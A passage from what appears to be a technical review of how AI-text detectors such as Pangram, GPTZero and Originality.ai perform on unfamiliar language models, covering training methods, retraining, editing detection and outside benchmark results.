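| o4-mini | 51.3% (35.6, 51.1, 67.1) | 29.8% (3.9, 19.0, 66.6) |

Adding Claude text to the training data cut the mean true positive rate on GPT-4o from 72.9% to 38.0%. Adding OpenAI text cut the mean rates on the Claude models from 48–59% to 35–37%. David suggests that more diverse training data introduced conflicting signals.

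The low means, however, seem to come from training runs that went wrong. With all eight models in the pool, the best of the three runs for each OpenAI model scored between 67% and 90%, while the other two always scored below 20%. The best results match or beat those of the narrower pool on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 and come within six points on the other two models, so a detector trained on both families can evidently work. With only three runs per pool, the 35-point difference on GPT-4o is about 1.2 times its standard error, and chance could easily have produced it.

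David also calculated each detector's FPR when it caught 90% of a model's text. Adding Claude text lowered this rate for GPT-3.5 (from 1.16% to 0.59%) and GPT-4.1 (from 0.73% to 0.55%), but raised it for GPT-4o (from 0.23% to 0.53%) and o4-mini (from 0.43% to 0.60%). All the test models were in the training pool, so the experiment shows only how broader training affects detection of familiar models, not unfamiliar ones.

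Training on more text doesn't necessarily help a detector handle a wider range of text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 1.5 million texts, mostly from four public benchmarks that include *RAID* and *MAGE*. They then trained another version with the complete *RAID* training set, which gave it about six times as much exposure to texts altered to evade detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, the true-positive rate rose by 0.55 points on *RAID* and fell by 3.4 points on *MAGE*. The gain on *RAID* is too small to mean much, because three runs of one configuration differed by 10.7 points.

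Another public detector, ADAL, shows how poorly a detector with a narrow training set can do on other texts. It caught 96% of *RAID*'s AI text at a 5% FPR. On three tests drawn from *MAGE* and HC3 Plus, an extended version of HC3, its average success rate on human and AI texts was only 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Mady and colleagues' own detector averaged 93%, but it had an advantage because its training data included other texts from the same collections.

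### Training for what the generators share

Domain-adversarial training uses the generator labels that the standard loss ignores. A second classifier learns to identify the generator from the encoder's summary vector, while training pushes the encoder to make this harder:

encoder loss = detection loss − μ × generator-identification loss,

where μ sets the weight of the second goal. Ideally, the encoder discards whatever separates one model from another and keeps what separates all of them from people. Mady and colleagues describe EAGLE, a method that Bhattacharjee and colleagues published in 2024, as a combination of this approach with contrastive learning.

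Contrastive learning works on pairs of texts. Sandhan and colleagues use a loss called InfoNCE. For a text with vector *z*, a matching text with vector *z⁺*, and a batch of texts with vectors *z₁* to *z_N*,

loss = −ln [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z_k)/τ)],

where sim is cosine similarity and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose that τ is 0.1, the matching text has a similarity of 0.8, and three human texts each have a similarity of 0.6 to an AI text. If the sum covers these four texts, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Pushing the human texts down to a similarity of 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.02. If the matching text comes from another generator, the encoder also has to give the two generators' texts similar vectors.

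Neither method guarantees that the encoder finds a trait that the generators share. It could identify model A's texts by one pattern and model B's by another, then give both the same vector. The second classifier could no longer tell A from B, and the contrastive loss would be low, but texts from a new model with neither pattern would still get vectors close to those of human texts.

Recent tests of contrastive learning have had mixed results. Sandhan and colleagues' detector, trained on *RAID*, did very well on ChatGPT's academic abstracts. On M4, a collection with several generators, domains and languages, it caught 4% of the AI text with an FPR of 1.8%, while Binoculars caught 44% at nearly the same FPR. Sandhan and colleagues blame the informal, noisier writing in M4, but the generators changed too, so the test can't show which change was responsible. Mady and colleagues found that a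 contrastive term didn't improve their best detector. They paired texts with paraphrases of them, which tests resistance to paraphrasing more than transfer between generators.

A more practical advantage of Sandhan and colleagues' method is that it is easy to update. They average the vectors of known human texts and of known AI texts, then compare a new text with the two averages. To cover a new model, they generate about 25 texts with it and update only the AI average, without retraining the encoder. They report substantial gains on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, neither of which was in the training data. After the update, though, these models are no longer held out. Moving the AI average also moves the boundary between the classes, so the developer has to measure the FPR on human text again.

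### Combining different detectors

If detectors fail on different models, a combination could do better than any one of them. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, combine a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a stylometric classifier with five features, and a score that compares a text's probability under a language model with that of slightly altered versions. They chose the weights on validation texts and typically got something close to

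score = 0.55 × RoBERTa + 0.30 × probability comparison + 0.15 × stylometry,

with a threshold of 0.5. Training used text from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. The test texts came from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a paraphrasing program, along with human scientific papers, and Kristanto and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.2%.

These weights leave the ensemble dependent on RoBERTa. Even if the other two detectors give a text the highest possible AI score, they contribute only 0.45, so RoBERTa still has to score it above 0.09. If RoBERTa, a fine-tuned network, gives an unfamiliar model's text a lower score than that, the ensemble will miss it. The overall accuracy could hide such a failure. An error rate of 5.8% on 10,000 test texts is 580 errors, and only 1,000 of the texts came from Claude 3 Opus. If all the errors were on those texts, the ensemble missed 58% of them.

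Mady and colleagues fed 30 stylometric features into a network alongside the encoder's summary vector. The features lowered the TPR in all four paired comparisons on *RAID*, and in one of them the TPR on poetry fell from 88% to 38%. On M4GT-Bench, which supplied no training data, the same features raised the TPR by about three points.

### Retraining after each release

The most reliable remedy is to train on text from the new model, and at a 1% false positive rate this takes little text. David had only about 1,000 texts from GPT-4.1, including those set aside for testing. A RoBERTa trained on such data caught 98% to 100% of GPT-4.1's text, compared with 57% for the one trained on GPT-3.5.

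Generating a few texts is only part of the work. A detector for general use needs examples in every domain it covers, with many kinds of prompt. Some models make these examples hard to collect. Pangram's developers left Claude out of a benchmark in 2024 because it rejected many of their requests and the answers it did give needed too much manual cleanup. After retraining, a detector's developers also have to set a new threshold and check it on thousands of human-written documents. If training is as unstable as in David's strictest tests, they need to train several versions and choose among them.

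Until the update is ready, the detector's overall TPR depends on how many writers have switched to the new model:

overall TPR = (1 − s) × TPR on covered models + s × TPR on the new model,

where *s* is the new model's share of the AI texts. With a TPR of 97% on covered models and 22% on the new one, as in the worst case in David's grids, the overall rate falls to 67% once the new model writes 40% of AI texts.

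If several companies release models, even a quickly updated detector will often not cover at least one company's latest model. Suppose each of four companies releases a model every four months and the detector's developer needs one month to cover it. Each company's latest model is then uncovered a quarter of the time. If the release dates are independent, at least one of the four is uncovered 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the time. A school can score old essays again after an update, but rescoring is less useful to a conference that has already announced its decisions.

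No developer can retrain a detector on every model, because companies and individuals also run private models and adapt public ones. Pangram's developers accept that they can't cover even every family of models, so a commercial detector still has to work on text from some models it wasn't trained on.

### How Pangram finds its training examples

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. The AI examples are "synthetic mirrors", each generated to match one human document. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives examples of the prompts. For a restaurant review, the prompt includes the star rating, business name and approximate length. For an essay, a language model suggests a title, then writes a new essay of similar length under it. Because topic and length match, the classifier can't use either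 to tell the human text from the AI text.

Generating a mirror for every human document would be far too expensive, and most would teach the classifier little. Emi and Spero found that it quickly learned to separate nearly all the pairs, after which most texts had a loss close to zero and barely affected training. They therefore search for hard cases:

1. They train a first classifier on a small part of the collection.
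2. They run it on the large pool of human documents and collect the ones it wrongly flags.
3. Language models write a mirror for each of these documents.
4. They add both the human texts and the mirrors to the training set and retrain.

This search looks for human texts that resemble AI writing, so it directly lowers the FPR. It can also help indirectly with unfamiliar generators. If fewer human texts get high scores, the developer can lower the threshold without exceeding the permitted FPR, and more AI text of every kind will score above it. The mirrors also give the classifier examples of AI text on topics and in formats where the difference from human writing is subtle. But they come from a limited set of models, so they don't show the classifier how models outside that set write.

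Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven open models that were absent from its training data, including versions of Qwen, Yi and SOLAR. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught between 99.6% and 100% of the roughly 1,300 texts from each model. This is the clearest held-out result for any commercial detector discussed here, and much better than David's average of 70% for transfer between models. But the company was testing its own product, and some of the models were not very different from familiar ones. Vicuna, for example, is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and Sun and colleagues found that two different models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues.

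A July 2024 update to the report gives similar results for GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3, but does not specify whether Pangram had trained on these models. Emi and Spero predicted that their detector would be the only one to keep working as language models became more capable.

### EditLens and the amount of editing

Many people use language models to edit their own writing, and neither "human" nor "AI" is a good label for the result. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much a model has edited a text. They calculate the similarity between a human original and its edited version, and treat lower similarity as more editing. They then train a network to predict the amount of editing from the edited version alone, since a teacher or editor seldom has the original. Saha and colleagues identify Pangram 3.0 as the commercial version of this detector.

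The version of EditLens that Shan and colleagues used labels a text human if it scores below 0.16, AI-generated if it scores above 0.63, and AI-edited if it scores in between. EditLens can also pick up words that editing models overuse. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" 21 times as often.

A single score can't distinguish a text with one heavily rewritten paragraph from a text with light changes throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore estimates how much of the text a model edited and how intensely, then multiplies the two to get the overall amount of editing. The result is 0.2 if the model edits 20% of a text at full intensity or all of it at an intensity of 0.2. These overall scores rank texts in almost the same order as EditLens, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 in two versions. This agreement is only weak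 evidence that either detector works on an unfamiliar model, because both could make the same mistakes.

### Three outside tests

Saha and colleagues also ran Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero on the hard subset of their peer reviews, which covers five models. The table compares the share of reviews that each detector labelled "AI" with the average result for the researchers' own RoBERTa across the five tests that each held out one model.

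| Detector | Human-written | AI-polished | Key points | Elaborate prompt | Basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 3.1% | 92.6% | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 3.4% | 89.4% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| RoBERTa, model held out | 0.0% | 3.6% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 98.4% |

Both commercial detectors caught most of the AI-generated reviews without being trained on the study's data. A RoBERTa classifier trained on text from a few models in the same domain did about as well on average, even on text from a model it wasn't trained on, but the commercial detectors also work in other domains.

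All three detectors also wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of polished reviews, and the rate depended on the polishing model. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for Qwen3, and GPTZero's ranged from 1.3% to 9.2% for the same two models. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the two highest rates for all three detectors. This suggests that the errors come more from heavier rewriting by these models than from gaps in any one detector's training data. If so, training on more generators won't remove most of these errors.

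Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. They set every detector's threshold for a false positive rate of about 1%. The table gives the share of AI passages each detector missed.

| Text from | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 |
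|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.15% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 99.7% |

The RoBERTa detector in the last column was trained only on text from one 2019 family of models and never updated, and by 2025 it was useless. Age may not be the only cause. Even at a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 90% of human passages, a rate so high that its scores may have been misread in the test.

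Originality.ai missed 13.7% of Claude Opus 4's passages but only 0.4% of Gemini's. Pangram caught nearly everything from both, so Opus's text was detectable, and Originality.ai's training probably covered it less well. GPTZero gives nearly all texts a score close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to adjust. It flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. To keep that rate below 0.5%, Jabarian and Imas had to set the threshold so high that GPTZero caught no AI text.

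Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial products on newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using the detector versions available in June 2026. Each model wrote passages of about 500 words from two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt contained only a short description of the topic. The imitation prompt contained five passages by a real author and an instruction to write in the same style.

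| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Basic-prompt passages missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages generated with a basic prompt. They missed 10% to 18% when the same models imitated an author, and 24% to 29% when the models imitated scientific writing. Training on a model's text is therefore not enough if the examples don't include the way people prompt it. Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in much smaller detectors, whose accuracy fell mainly when the prompt contained human-written examples.

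Which model was hardest to detect also depended on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of those by each of the other two models, while Originality.ai did worst on GPT-5.5, missing 27%. Differences in training data are a more likely explanation than one model being better at sounding human, which should have made that model the hardest for every detector. However, each of these percentages comes from only 99 passages.

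Epoch counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss, because no passage had two authors. Counting it as a detection would lower the share of imitations that Pangram missed from 10% to 6%, and the share that GPTZero missed from 11% to 9%.

### Were the models unfamiliar?

These results may mean that sufficiently broad training largely solves the problem for ordinary text. A detector trained on many models and domains may have to rely on what the models share, because no single model's habits are enough to separate AI text from human text. Pangram's results on seven open models support this interpretation, as does its success on three successive groups of newer models since Emi and Spero made their prediction.

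The other possible explanation is that the companies retrain their detectors often. Pangram 3.0 came out after all five models in Saha and colleagues' test, so its developers could have trained it on any of them. In that case, high scores would show that the company keeps up with new releases, but they would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on models it has not yet been trained on or never will be.

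Outsiders can't easily decide between the two, and published descriptions differ even on how the products work. Epoch says GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies, while Saha and colleagues describe it as a classifier trained on a very large collection of human texts and AI mirrors.

GPTZero may have learned to recognise Undetectable AI, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detection, whoever wrote the underlying text. It still caught 87% of AI-generated reviews after Undetectable AI had rewritten them. It also flagged 66% of human-written, AI-polished reviews that had gone through the tool, up from 3% before. In Jabarian and Imas's test, however, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of passages rewritten by another tool, StealthGPT, depending on the genre and model. The two tests used different kinds of text and different versions of GPTZero,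 so the difference may have another cause.

Jabarian and Imas's study comes closest to testing a detector on a newly released model. They used a version of Pangram's interface labelled May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude 4. The detector missed almost none of the text from either Claude 4 model. If Pangram had finished training that version before the release, this would be strong evidence that it generalised to a new model, though the company may well have trained it on earlier Claude models. But the label may describe only the interface, and the detector behind it could have changed before the test. Epoch notes that companies can update their detectors without notice.

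A better test would score a new model's text within days of its release, using a detector that the company had finished training before the release. None of the three outside tests did this. The test would need little text, since 300 passages without a miss would put the true miss rate below about 1%. Dating each detector version would also help. The GPTZero version in Epoch's test is dated 11 May 2026, and if that marks the end of training, it was not trained on any model released later.
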